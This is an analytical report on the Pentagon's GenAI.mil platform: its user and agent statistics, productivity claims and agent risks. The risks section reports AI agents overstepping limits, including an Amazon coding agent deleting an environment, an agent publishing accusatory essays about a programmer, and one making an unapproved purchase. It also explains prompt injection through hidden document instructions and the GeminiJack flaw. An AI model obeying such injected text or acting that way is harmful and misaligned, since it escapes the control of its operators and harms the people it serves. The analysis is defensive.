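By mid-April 2026, about five weeks after Agent Designer opened, Pentagon staff had built 103,000 agents with it. By about November they had built more than half a million. The number of people who had ever used GenAI.mil, with or without agents, grew from one million in January to at least 1.7 million in September.

Neither the Pentagon nor Google appears to publish regular statistics, so these figures come from speeches, interviews, press releases and testimony. Some of them contradict each other.

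| Date | Users | Agents | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2025 | 500,000 within a week of opening | | Karen Dahut, head of Google Public Sector |
| Early January 2026 | 1 million within a month | | Dahut |
| February | Over 1 million | | Pentagon press release |
| Mid-March | | Over 40,000 in the first week | Google-sponsored web page |
| Mid-April | | Over 103,000 | Unnamed Pentagon official |
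| 23 April | Over 1.2 million | 100,000 | Jacob Glassman |
| 23 April | Over 1.3 million active | | Gavin Kliger |
| 14 May | Over 1.2 million | Over 60,000 | Cameron Stanley |
| 20 May | About 1.5 million using AI | | Emil Michael |
| 12 June | 1.5 million using AI "every day" | | Michael |
| 23 June | Over 1.6 million | Hundreds of thousands | CDAO |
| 30 June | 1.7 million | Over 100,000 | Stanley |
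| 13 August | 1.7 million active | 100,000 | Joshua Marcuse, Google |
| 22 September | 1.7 million ever, about 500,000 almost daily | | James Mazol, Michael's deputy |
| 24 September (published) | Over 2 million in one week | | The Pentagon's "top AI officer" |
| About November | | Over half a million | Google-sponsored web page |

The first and last agent counts come from Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, an undated page that Google paid for. A stamp in the filename of its preview image suggests the page dates from 2 November 2026. No official seems to have given a new count of users since September.

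The user counts cover the whole platform. ChatGPT and Grok joined it at the end of August, so the September figures no longer measure only the use of Google's products.

### Ever, actively or daily

Officials rarely say what they mean by a user. According to DefenseScoop, Glassman's 1.2 million were "discrete users", which presumably means that each person is counted once. On the same day, Kliger told Nextgov that more than 1.3 million people were actively using the platform. A count of active users should be smaller than a count of everyone who has used the platform, because it leaves out people who tried it and stopped. Kliger's figure was larger, so both men were probably giving the same running total, taken at different times or rounded differently.

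Marcuse, who directs defense strategy at Google's public-sector business, also wrote of 1.7 million "active users" in *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026), an essay for the Washington think tank CNAS. But in September Mazol used the same number for everyone who had ever used the platform. He said about half a million, or about 30% of them, were "power users" who seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). This was a rough estimate, which he introduced with "I would say".

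The claim that 1.5 million people use AI daily began with Michael, who told an audience in June that "one and a half million people out of three and a half million" were using AI every day, according to the transcript in Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026). The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* changed this to 1.5 million daily users of GenAI.mil. Three weeks earlier, Michael had described the 1.5 million only as the department's AI users, without saying how often they used it.

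Michael's figure of 1.5 million daily users is hard to believe given the number of prompts, or requests typed into the system. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports that Michael's own office counted 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts in a LinkedIn post. If 1.5 million people each typed one prompt per working day, they would reach 57 million in 38 working days, or less than eight weeks, but the platform had been open for at least four months. Some of the 1.5 million may have been using other AI tools, since Michael didn't limit the number to GenAI.mil, but those tools are unlikely to account for most of the gap.

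The figures in the same post work out to about 44 prompts per user since the platform opened. CDO Magazine published its article on 22 May but did not date the post, which may have been several weeks old. Depending on the post's age, the average user typed between eight and eleven prompts a month. This is not much, since a single piece of work can easily take five or six prompts as the user corrects the first answer. The average may not describe a typical user, though, because a minority of heavy users could have typed most of the 57 million prompts while several hundred thousand people asked one question in December and never used the platform again.

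### Two million in one week

Mazol's total is also hard to reconcile with another figure from the same week in September. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributes that count to the Pentagon's top AI officer, presumably Stanley. The platform can't have had two million different users in a week if only 1.7 million people had ever used it.

Mazol's figure was probably out of date. Stanley had already given 1.7 million on 30 June (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). CDAO had counted 1.6 million only a week earlier, yet the number then stayed at 1.7 million for twelve weeks. Growth may have stopped over the summer, but it seems more likely that officials kept repeating a number they knew. ChatGPT and Grok could also have brought in new users when they arrived in September.

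An out-of-date total doesn't fully explain the two million weekly users, however. Unless the true total was far above two million by then, nearly everyone who had ever tried the platform must have used it in that one week. That would be remarkable for any office software, especially when only about half a million people used the platform almost daily. The weekly figure may also have counted some people more than once, for example by treating someone who used both Gemini and ChatGPT as two users. Without a definition of the weekly count, 1.7 million is the safer figure for how many people had tried GenAI.mil by September, though it may be somewhat low.

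The officials also disagree about how many potential users there are. Kliger and Mazol said three million, and Michael said three and a half million. Marcuse wrote that 1.7 million was more than 42% of the "total defense population", which implies a total of about four million. The same 1.7 million users could be 57%, 49% or 42% of the workforce, depending on whom the official includes.

### The starting figure of 80,000

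Michael and Mazol both measure the platform's growth from 80,000 users, but they date that figure differently. Mazol dated it to the start of the second Trump administration, in January 2025. In May 2026 Michael said it was the average before he took his job nearly a year earlier, and the Department of War (2026) used it to calculate that AI use had risen by 1,775%. In June Michael dated the figure to December 2025.

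The 80,000 users The Next Web gave as GenAI.mil's starting figure must be people who were using earlier tools. The Next Web wrote that the platform took off once Gemini arrived, but Gemini was there from the first day, and Dahut counted half a million users within a week.

The figure looks low even as a count of those people, since an Air Force spokesperson reported 700,000 NIPRGPT users to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It also matches the early count of NIPRGPT users from 2024. That may be a coincidence, but briefings could easily have kept repeating the old number.

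Both numbers could be right if the 80,000 were regular users and the 700,000 were everyone who had ever logged in. The department did describe the 80,000 as an average. But then it makes no sense to set 80,000 regular users against 1.5 or 1.7 million people who had used GenAI.mil at least once. Two fairer comparisons are possible:

| What is compared | Before GenAI.mil | September 2026 | Growth |
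|---|---|---|---|
| People who had ever used the tool | 700,000 (NIPRGPT) | 1.7 million | About 2.4 times |
| People using AI regularly | 80,000 | About 500,000 | About 6 times |

Both estimates are rough. The first leaves out people who used only CamoGPT, Ask Sage or another early tool, and counting them would make the growth smaller still. The second holds only if officials meant similar things by "regular use" in both years. Even so, AI use at the Pentagon has clearly grown a lot, though probably by less than the nearly twentyfold increase the department announced.

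### How many agents there are

Staff built over 40,000 agents in the first week. Stanley had expected "a handful", according to the Google-sponsored page. Staff then built about 16,000 a week until mid-April, when an official told Breaking Defense the total was 103,000. To reach half a million by early November, they would have had to build about 14,000 a week after mid-April.

At that pace there would have been roughly 240,000 agents by 23 June, which is consistent with CDAO's "hundreds of thousands". Stanley gave a lower figure of 100,000 a week later, and Marcuse repeated it in August. Both were probably quoting the April total, though "more than 100,000" was still true.

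Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in May, in *Written Statement for the Record*, that the platform had "deployed over 60,000 AI agents", about 40,000 fewer than the official had counted a month earlier. He might have left out agents that people had built but never used. But CDAO, his own office, also wrote of "deploying" agents in June, and if it also excluded unused agents, the number would have had to more than triple in under six weeks. A simpler explanation is that his staff drafted the statement with figures from late March, when the total would have been passing 60,000, in which case Congress received a count about six weeks old.

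These totals don't measure how many different jobs the agents do. Sharing an agent was awkward in the spring, so ten officers who needed the same kind of report could have built ten nearly identical agents. The totals may also include agents that their builders tested once and forgot, since no official has mentioned removing idle ones.

### How often staff use the agents

The best evidence is the number of sessions. A session is one use of one agent by one user. The official told Breaking Defense in mid-April that the platform had recorded more than 1.1 million sessions and was averaging about 180,000 a week.

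The 1.1 million sessions average out to about 11 for each of the 103,000 agents since the launch, or fewer than two a week. The true averages for custom agents may be lower, because the official gave a total for all agent sessions, which may include those with ready-made agents.

Use is also very uneven. Breaking Defense explained that a popular agent might have thousands of sessions a week, while a niche one might run only once. If 100 popular agents each had 1,000 sessions a week, they would account for 100,000 of the 180,000 sessions, leaving 80,000 for nearly 103,000 other agents. At least a fifth of all agents would then go unused in a given week, and probably many more, since some of the others would run several times.

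Weekly sessions had also fallen. Agent Designer had been available for slightly less than five weeks, so 1.1 million sessions means an average of at least 220,000 a week. By mid-April the weekly figure was nearly a fifth lower. Some decline is normal after a launch, because people try a new tool out of curiosity and builders run an agent repeatedly while they test it. But the growing number of agents wasn't yet leading to more use.

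The session count also puts an upper limit on how many people could have been using agents. Even if each of the 180,000 weekly sessions had belonged to a different person, only 15% of the platform's 1.2 million users would have been using agents. The real share must have been lower, since some people used agents more than once a week. So in April, most people on GenAI.mil were still using it as a chatbot.

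This may have changed since. The only session count to appear later, 870,000 in the LinkedIn post, is lower than the earlier 1.1 million. A running total can't fall, so the post probably dates from early April. If weekly sessions had stayed at 180,000 while the number of agents grew to half a million, the average agent would run about once every three weeks. Use has probably grown along with the number of users, but Google's page gives only the number of agents.

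### What the counts leave out

A session count doesn't measure the quality of the results. If the captain runs her agent four times on one exercise because the first three drafts ignored the radio log, the platform records four sessions. It records only one for a colleague whose agent produces a usable draft on the first attempt, so the worse agent appears to be used four times as much. The counts also don't show whether anyone used the draft or how long it took to check. The Next Web noted in June that the Pentagon had not disclosed error rates or any assessment of the platform's output quality.

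High numbers are also weak evidence that staff like the platform. Kliger called its growth "organic" and said that the department didn't prescribe how people should use the tools. But Glassman said that staff were "pressurized to use it", partly because the department had lost people and had more work during the war with Iran, and that its leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil. Many people would have tried almost any tool under that pressure and Hegseth's order to log in. The half a million near-daily users Mazol reported are better evidence that some staff find it useful, since an order to log in doesn't usually make people come back every day.

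Glassman put little weight on the number of users, which he called "an interesting indicator". He cared more about efficiency, but said there won't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for it. He compared the problem to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with PCs and Microsoft Word.

He has a point about the department as a whole. An office that changes its software often changes its staffing and workload too, and a clerk may spend the time saved on one memo writing a longer one. But individual tasks are much easier to measure, and officials already quote hours saved on particular reports. The Pentagon could give an agent to half of the offices that write the same kind of report, then compare how long each half takes, including checking, and how many errors a reviewer finds. This trial would cost little compared with a platform for three million people, and it would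 measure the agents' effect on time and errors, which counts of users and agents can't.

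## What staff report doing with the platform

Pentagon officials often illustrate the value of GenAI.mil with jobs that staff finished much faster than before. The cases with figures are these:

| Task | Time before | Time with AI | Who gave the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations order for an Army exercise | Six months (Bloomberg) or six to nine months (Michael) | Six weeks | Bloomberg and Emil Michael |
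| Yearly report to Congress | 200 hours | Five hours | Michael |
| Database at Navy Recruiting Command | Several years | Three months | Gavin Kliger's team |
| Statements of work at a Defense Logistics Agency laboratory | Weeks | Hours | Kliger's team |

No outside body appears to have measured any of these savings. Staff also don't attribute them to agents, so their accounts are mainly evidence about what staff can do with a chatbot.

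### The exercise planners at Fort Bragg

The XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, writes an operations order before a large exercise. The order sets out each unit's situation, its task and how it will get supplies. With annexes on subjects such as fuel, medical care and communications, the order can exceed 2,000 pages.

According to Bloomberg, nine staff took six months to prepare a Baltic scenario with up to 50,000 simulated soldiers. With GenAI.mil, they took six weeks to prepare a similar one for US Southern Command, which covers Central and South America and the Caribbean. They did this before the agents were available.

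Michael (2026), in *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael*, told a House subcommittee that such an order had historically taken six to nine months, and that nine writers using GenAI.mil had replicated the output of the entire corps staff. His account is more impressive than Bloomberg's, but by his own description the old method also relied on a team of writers, who stood in for hundreds of senior officers. Bloomberg's comparison is fairer because it looks at the same small team before and after.

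Part of the saving probably came from the planners having done the job before. They had formats, lists of units and standing procedures from the Baltic order, and many of these would apply in any region. If half of the earlier text could be reused, the second order would have taken about three months without AI, and GenAI.mil would have cut that to six weeks. That is still a large gain, but it is about half the size of the one Bloomberg's figures suggest.

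The change of scenario could have affected the result in either direction. A new region needs new maps, opponents and supply routes, which adds work. But if the second exercise involved a smaller force, it would have needed a shorter order.

Staff use AI partly to adapt old material, so it is hard to separate the effect of AI from the effect of reuse. For example, the 732nd Air Mobility Squadron used Gemini to adapt another squadron's logistics exercise to Arctic conditions, according to the 515th Air Mobility Operations Wing's *732nd AMS leverages artificial intelligence to enhance Arctic TTX*. Starting with an existing exercise would have saved the squadron time even if it had made every change by hand.

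The planners could run a fair test within a single order. They would randomly choose which annexes to draft with GenAI.mil and which to write by hand, then log the hours spent on each, including corrections. Experienced officers would grade the annexes without knowing which ones used GenAI.mil. Since the same people would be working on the same scenario with the same old files, neither reuse of those files nor a change of region could explain any difference.

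Michael called the Southern Command order "complete" but didn't say who had checked it or how many corrections it needed, which would matter as much as the time involved. The order's length wouldn't tell us much about its quality, and a busy commander might well prefer a shorter document. In an Army staff exercise described in Small Wars Journal, intelligence and executive summaries rarely exceeded three pages in earlier years, but averaged 20 once staff used an AI model.

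Mistakes also do less harm in exercises than in wars. If an exercise order puts a bridge in the wrong place, the players lose some time and may learn from the error. Michael wants similar speed in real conflicts. He told the Hudson Institute audience that writing orders for them was a "multi-week process" he hoped to cut to an hour.

In an account for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, three members of a brigade staff in the 101st Airborne Division described using AI to draft an order. Software transcribed a 20-minute planning discussion, and half an hour later an AI tool, which may not have been GenAI.mil, had turned the transcript into a draft. The staff had already made the decisions during the discussion, so the tool saved them only the writing, which may take less time than deciding what to do.

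The XVIII Airborne Corps may not be typical either. It was already the subject of a Georgetown University report on military AI, cited in the Army War College's *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight*. A headquarters with less AI experience might save less time.

### Reports to Congress

Jacob Glassman told a conference in April that one of his teams had owed Congress a report but was short of people, so he told them to use GenAI.mil and "do the best you can". About a week later, the team told him it was the best report they had written in five years, DefenseScoop reported. Glassman didn't name the report or say how long earlier ones had taken. The team was also judging its own work, and reporting to the boss who had told them to use the tool.

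In June, Michael said that AI could draft a report in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. He was listing things employees had discovered they could do, starting with job descriptions, and was speaking as an imagined employee: "Let me load all the papers onto it". He may have had a real report in mind, but he didn't identify one.

It is also unclear whether the five hours included checking the draft against the papers. If that took another 20 hours, the total would be 25, and the work would be done eight times as fast, rather than 40 times. His example was an annual report, so the office could presumably have started with last year's text, and 200 hours would be the wrong baseline if it was the time needed to write the report from scratch.

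Rogelberg (2026), in the Fortune article *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, presented Michael's remark alongside a figure of about 1,400 mandated reports. The figure comes from *Defense Management* (2022), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. By the Pentagon's count, new reporting requirements rose from 513 in fiscal year 2000 to 1,429 in 2020. The count includes briefings as well as written reports.

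As a rough estimate, if each of 1,400 reports took 200 hours and AI cut that by 195 hours, the Pentagon would save 273,000 hours a year. That is the work of about 130 full-time employees, in a department of roughly three million people. The saving would be useful but would hardly change how the department runs.

The Pentagon may not have the records to measure how much time AI saves. GAO found in 2022 that the department had limited data on how well its reporting process performed, and that officials tracked reporting requirements in separate systems. But because it produces so many recurring reports, it could compare offices that use AI with offices that don't. Congressional staff could grade the reports without knowing which offices used AI, and count how often they had to ask the Pentagon for missing information.

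Critics have been more concerned about accuracy than about hours. Congress uses these reports to hold the military to account for how it spends public money. In *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026), which hashmag.gr published in Greek, Ars Technica covered Michael's remarks, noted that it was unclear how the Pentagon checks AI-written reports, and warned that errors could undermine this oversight. Rogelberg thought it was still unclear whether the work was any good, and the Pentagon didn't respond to her request for comment. Lawmakers don't seem to have commented publicly.

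When the Hudson Institute's interviewer asked about hallucinations, Michael said there were "risks in everything" and compared the rules for AI with those for a web browser. The comparison doesn't work well for these reports, because a browser can lead an employee to a false statement but doesn't write it into a document that the office sends to Congress as its own.

Faster drafting could also weaken oversight even if the drafts contain no errors. An official who has to explain why a programme is late must first find out why. If a model can assemble a plausible explanation from old papers, the office can meet its deadline without anyone looking into the delay. Still, a short-staffed office might otherwise send its report late or write it badly, and GAO had found delays in the process well before GenAI.mil existed. A model's draft that staff check carefully could serve Congress better than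 a late report.

### The Navy database and the logistics laboratory

Kliger's team gave Nextgov two smaller examples in April. In the first, someone at Navy Recruiting Command used Gemini to build an automated database for managing personnel and accounts. The work reportedly took three months instead of several years, and the database would save an estimated ten weeks of labour a year.

The saving of ten weeks a year is easy to believe. That is about a fifth of one person's working time, so if the builder worked on the database full time for three months, it would save as much time as it took to build in about 16 months. The estimate that it would have taken "several years" without AI is harder to assess, because nobody built the same database that way. The estimate might assume an amateur working in spare moments, in which case a professional with ordinary database software might also have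 finished in three months.

Reuse is a less obvious explanation here than at Fort Bragg, though an earlier, unfinished attempt at the database would have helped. The Navy could check the yearly saving quite easily by logging the hours staff spent on these tasks before and after the database arrived, and doing the same at an office without it. It would need to subtract the time spent on upkeep, which could grow when the builder moves to another post. To test the claim about years, it would have to give two similar builders the same specification and let only one use Gemini.

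The other example came from the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and distributes supplies for the armed forces. A laboratory director there used generative AI to cut the time for drafting statements of work "from weeks to hours". This reportedly helped the laboratory secure $1 million in last-minute funding for modernisation.

Speed was valuable here because an office that misses a funding deadline may get nothing. But AI didn't save the $1 million. The Pentagon would probably have spent it on something else, so another office may have lost the money that the laboratory gained.

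The time saved is uncertain too. "Weeks" may include days when a draft sat in someone's inbox, while "hours" may cover only the writing. The director might also have had statements from earlier purchases to copy. The laboratory could test the saving by randomly choosing which of its next 20 statements to draft with AI, letting staff reuse old statements in every case, and recording working hours and calendar days separately. It should also count the contracts that needed changing because the statement had left something out, since many such changes would mean that the work had only been postponed until after the contract.

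### The GenAI.mil Task Force

*Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption* (Collins, 2026) reports that in May 2026 CDAO announced a task force that would place technical experts in operational units. Captains Ryan Hetrick of the Army and Anthony McHugh of the Air Force lead it. By July the task force was helping the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps streamline their work, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). The division belongs to the corps, and both have their headquarters at Fort Bragg. The task force was therefore working in the same organisation that had produced the platform's best-known success, so good results there would be weak evidence about the rest of the military.

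ExecutiveGov reported that CDAO said the task force would spread "proven AI capabilities", but CDAO doesn't seem to have published measurements showing that they work. The closest thing to a result comes from US Transportation Command, which moves troops and equipment around the world. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that technical experts working beside the command's staff built dozens of prototype apps during the war with Iran. The experts may not have belonged to the task force or used GenAI.mil. The number of prototypes, like the number of agents, also doesn't show whether anyone kept using them.

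Even a measured saving would be hard to interpret, because a unit gets an expert and AI at the same time. A good programmer who spends a month with a transport staff might save them hours a week by fixing a spreadsheet, without any AI. Experts may also reuse work from their last unit, which would make later units look like faster adopters.

The task force could get a clearer answer by randomizing the order in which units receive help, then timing the same routine tasks in units with an expert and units still waiting for one. To separate the AI's effect from the expert's, it would also need to send some experts who use only conventional software. McHugh seems well qualified to design such a trial because he has worked as an operations research analyst and has a master's degree in econometrics.

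### Other accounts, favourable and unfavourable

Most other descriptions of the platform in use are brief, and many come from the military's own news services. Major General Jeff Farris, who commands the Army's civil affairs and psychological operations troops, said that AI saved soldiers "a lot of time" in preparing material for commanders, but gave no figure, according to DVIDS's *Army Reserve Civil Affairs Soldiers Train Using AI-Driven Scenarios*. Army doctrine writers told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that they use AI to suggest ideas, correct grammar and analyse reports from exercises. These tasks don't require the model to be an expert in Army doctrine, so they are probably closer to what most staff do with the platform than writing a 2,000-page order.

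Most of the complaints are older, though Silas Schaeffer's criticism of Agent Designer dates from the spring. In December 2025 a defense official said that Ask Sage and CamoGPT had "more security and applications" than GenAI.mil, according to SOAA. The early complaints about training were still partly valid months later. Michael told the Hudson Institute that by June 50,000 people had taken an hour-long course with Google and more were on a waiting list, but that was only about one in 30 of the 1.5 million users he claimed.

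Neither kind of account is representative. Officials choose successes to show reporters and Congress, while staff who went back to their old methods because GenAI.mil didn't help them have little reason to tell anyone.

Surveys of other workplaces suggest there could be many such people. Rogelberg cites a survey by WalkMe, a software company, in which more than half of workers had bypassed AI tools and done the work by hand, and only 9% trusted AI with complex tasks. She also cites Goldman Sachs analysts, who found that AI saved workers up to an hour a day but that productivity gains were modest at best, because too few companies had adopted it. An hour a day is far less than the Pentagon's examples imply, but the two are compatible, because someone who drafts one report 40 times faster may still spend most of the week on other work.

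Michael said the department does case studies of how people use the platform and spreads the useful ideas. This is a sensible way to teach staff what to try, but it can't establish an average saving unless the studies include failures. The Pentagon also had few people to examine such claims from a safety point of view. Its office for overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

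## Errors and security risks in staff-built agents

If a chatbot misreads a date, the user often sees the mistake in its next answer and can correct it before going on. An agent uses the wrong date in its next step. The captain's agent misread "convoy late" and, based on that error, recommended an earlier departure.

Small error rates add up over several steps. Suppose her agent finds the relevant log entries, extracts the times, matches them to the planned events, works out what caused each delay and writes the report. If each step is right 98% of the time, and a mistake in any of them spoils the result, the chance of a correct report is 0.98 to the fifth power, or about 90%. The platform averaged 180,000 agent sessions a week in April. If every session had been a job like this, about 17,000 a week would have produced a flawed report.

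The 98% is invented, and many sessions are probably simpler than this one. Mistakes also tend to cluster. A badly scanned log can cause errors at several steps of one job while other jobs go well, which would leave fewer flawed drafts than the calculation suggests. But the total depends heavily on the error rate, ranging from about 9,000 flawed drafts a week if each step is right 99% of the time to over 40,000 at 95%. Without a published error rate, outsiders can't say which figure is closest.

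Someone doing the same five steps with a chatbot could catch errors at each step. If chatbot users caught half of the errors, about 9,000 drafts a week would go wrong instead of 17,000. People who checked only an agent's finished drafts would do as well if they also caught half of the errors, but that is harder because a finished draft doesn't show the log entries that the agent skipped.

### Instructions hidden in documents

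Some errors are caused deliberately through prompt injection, which is text hidden in a document or message that an AI system wrongly treats as an instruction. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the retrieved passages together as text and can't always distinguish instructions from reference material. For example, a supplier could put a sentence in a long proposal telling any AI system to describe the proposal as fully compliant. If a contracting officer's agent followed it, she would get a favourable summary and might never read the page with the sentence on it.

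Noma Security found a flaw of this kind in Gemini Enterprise and called it GeminiJack. Noma showed that an outsider could use it to extract a customer's information. According to SC Media, Noma reported the flaw to Google in June 2025, and the two companies had fixed it by November. Google confirmed receipt of the report in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*.

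Google changed how Gemini Enterprise handles retrieved content to block hidden instructions. It also separated its search service from the processes in which Gemini follows instructions, according to Ticong's *GeminiJack Zero-Click Flaw Exposed Millions of Users in Google Workspace AI*. Noma published its findings on 8 December, the day before GenAI.mil opened, so the Pentagon's platform presumably started with the repaired version. Google didn't disclose the technical details of the repair, so it's hard to judge how well it would stop other attacks of this kind.

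Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describe two other flaws, both with 2026 reference numbers, in a programming toolkit for Google's related developer platform. Google has fixed both in newer versions, but customers with older copies may need to update. Most people who build agents on GenAI.mil write no code, so they would have no reason to use the toolkit.

Prompt injection remains a risk for staff-built agents because they read text that other people wrote, including web pages. Google's Model Armor filter could help, but Google tells IL4 customers to switch it off for now, and it isn't public whether GenAI.mil uses it.

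### Access to more data than the task needs

The harm from a misread or malicious instruction depends on what the agent can access. The permission check that Olness described for the War Data Platform stops a clerk from using an agent to get around the access rules. It does less to limit this harm, because many people are allowed to see far more than a task requires. A logistics officer may have access to supply records for a whole division when her agent needs only those of one battalion. If a hidden instruction told the agent to search the rest, the check would allow it.

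Security specialists recommend least-privilege access, giving an agent only the access its task requires. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a short survey for a Pentagon-sponsored information centre, Friar and Payne (2025) passed on this advice nine months before Agent Designer opened. Their list of measures also included full visibility into what agents do, and session records that let an investigator trace each action to an identity. They warned that agents might work faster than people could monitor them.

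The best-known example of an agent with too much access comes from Amazon. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* summarises the Financial Times account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division let Kiro, an AI coding tool, make changes to a system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior employee told the newspaper that this and another outage were "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the agent work without human intervention.

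Amazon rejected the newspaper's explanation. It blamed a user who had misconfigured the access controls, and said any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon said it received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and called the claim of a second outage at the cloud division "entirely false". A spokesperson told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

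The two accounts of the December outage are mostly compatible. Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper's original story already included Amazon's view that a user was to blame. Amazon is probably right that the access settings made the outage possible. But this isn't very reassuring for the Pentagon, where staff have built hundreds of thousands of agents. Most of those staff aren't engineers, and they can give an agent too much access just as Amazon's engineers can.

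In the spring, agents on GenAI.mil couldn't have caused an outage like this one, because they had no live connection to a system they could delete. This limit annoyed users but was probably their best protection. That protection would weaken if the Pentagon adopted the newer commercial workflows, which have broad email permissions.

Breaking Defense mentioned two more cases that sceptics cite. One agent posted essays accusing a programmer of "prejudice" after he refused its request to change some code. Another, running a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal, bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes". Unlike Schaeffer's agents on GenAI.mil, these agents could publish or spend without anyone's approval.

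### Shared agents and outdated rules

An agent's mistakes matter more if many people use it. In July 2026, instructors at a workshop at Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma showed staff how to build an agent that answers from a single official document, such as the rules on uniforms or the recently updated fitness standards. Highland explained in *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd as Department of War scales enterprise AI* that supervisors in neighbouring squadrons can read the same long instruction and reach different conclusions, whereas a shared agent could give everyone the same sourced answer in seconds.

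This is a good use for an agent, since the source is short and the user can look up the cited paragraph. But consistency also makes some errors harder to notice. Suppose the Air Force changes its fitness standards in October and the agent's builder, who has moved to another base, never replaces the file. Every squadron would then get the same outdated answer, correctly cited to the old file. When supervisors looked up the rules themselves, a disagreement between two of them might have led someone to check. The error would also repeat, unlike the random mistakes in the five-step example. An agent that errs at random on 2% of questions would mislead about 20 of 1,000 users who each asked one, while an outdated rule would mislead everyone who asked about it.

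In a separate statement, Amazon said one of several outages on its shopping site involved an engineer who followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company again denied that AI was the cause, and said its systems had allowed a user's error to have a broader impact than it should have. It updated its internal guidance afterwards.

If agents were easier to share than they were on GenAI.mil in the spring, good ones would be more useful, but bad ones would spread further. Giving every widely shared agent an owner and a review date would help with outdated files, though the review date only works if someone rereads the source.

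### Unclassified facts that become sensitive together

An agent can also create a security problem without making a mistake. The Air Force had warned NIPRGPT users that an AI system could combine harmless items into something more sensitive. Olness called this "classification by aggregation" and told staff that AI speeds it up because it can quickly compare datasets that a person might never have put side by side.

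One unclassified file might list which of a brigade's vehicles are awaiting repair, another might list late deliveries of parts, and a third might show when the mechanics are on leave. If an officer planning repairs asked her agent to combine them, it would produce a table of the weeks in which the brigade could hardly move. An enemy would find that table much more useful than any of the three files, and it might well be classified, but it would already be on the unclassified network.

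The officer had permission to read all three files, so the access controls wouldn't stop her. Checking the table for accuracy wouldn't help either, because its accuracy is what makes it dangerous. Olness told users to take "extreme caution" when combining datasets in one prompt, which is sensible but requires them to foresee that the answer will be sensitive. A software warning when someone combines certain kinds of data would be more dependable than relying on users to remember that advice.

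### What human review can catch

The Pentagon's main safeguard is that a person checks the draft. The Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) requires users to verify any output before using it for official purposes and holds them accountable for the product. The instructors at Tinker told staff much the same.

Human review works best when the user knows the subject and can compare the draft with a short source. It works less well when the agent has left something out, because nothing in the draft shows the omission. It can also fail when every fact is correct. Olness considered false correlations more dangerous than invented text. In his example, an AI system attributes a part's failures to a military standard when the real cause is a supply chain problem. The failures and the standard are both real, so a reviewer who checked them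 would find nothing wrong unless she also asked what else could explain the failures.

He advised staff to check the original documents, compare summaries of data with the underlying records, and ask a colleague to review important analysis. The review is most useful if the colleague also has the sources, because someone who reads only the draft may find it convincing for the same reasons the first reader did.

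Careful checking also uses up some of the time that the agent saves. If a report takes four hours by hand and an agent drafts it in five minutes, an officer who spends an hour checking it still saves nearly three hours. If she skims it for five minutes, she saves almost four. A busy office has a reason to skim, because it gains the extra hour immediately, while a missed error may cause problems months later or in another unit.

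The Pentagon could measure how well human review works by planting known mistakes in practice drafts and counting how many staff find. If staff caught 80%, the 17,000 flawed drafts in the hypothetical week would fall to about 3,500. The officials who describe human review as a safeguard haven't said what share of mistakes staff actually catch.

### Training

By March 2026, the Pentagon had trained about 26,000 people to use its AI tools. The platform had about 1.2 million users in April, so roughly one in 46 had been trained. In June, Michael put the number trained at 50,000. Neither Google nor the Pentagon seems to have published a later total.

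Google Cloud said it ran regular training sessions and office hours with CDAO. At a workshop at Tinker, latecomers stood along the walls, and Google said the turnout was its largest yet for an in-person Pentagon workshop.

The services began to make training compulsory in May. All active-duty and reserve Marines must take a Basic AI Course before the end of 2026, and new Marines within 12 months of finishing entry-level training, according to DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps mandates ‘Basic AI’ training course for all troops*. Civilian employees are only "highly encouraged" to take it. The Corps was planning intermediate and advanced courses for the next fiscal year. On the day the Corps issued its order, the Air Force's senior enlisted leader announced a plan to give every airman basic AI literacy, according to Aviation A2Z's *US Air Force Launches AI Training Program for All Airmen* (2026).

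The Marine course should reach far more people than Google's, but it takes only about 45 minutes and aims at "awareness rather than technical expertise". That is enough time to explain that models can produce false information, but it is unlikely to teach someone how to test an agent, limit its access or recognise when combined data has become sensitive. The Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* also lets students do the practical exercises on a personal device with a commercial AI tool, so they might finish the course without opening the platform they are supposed to use at work.

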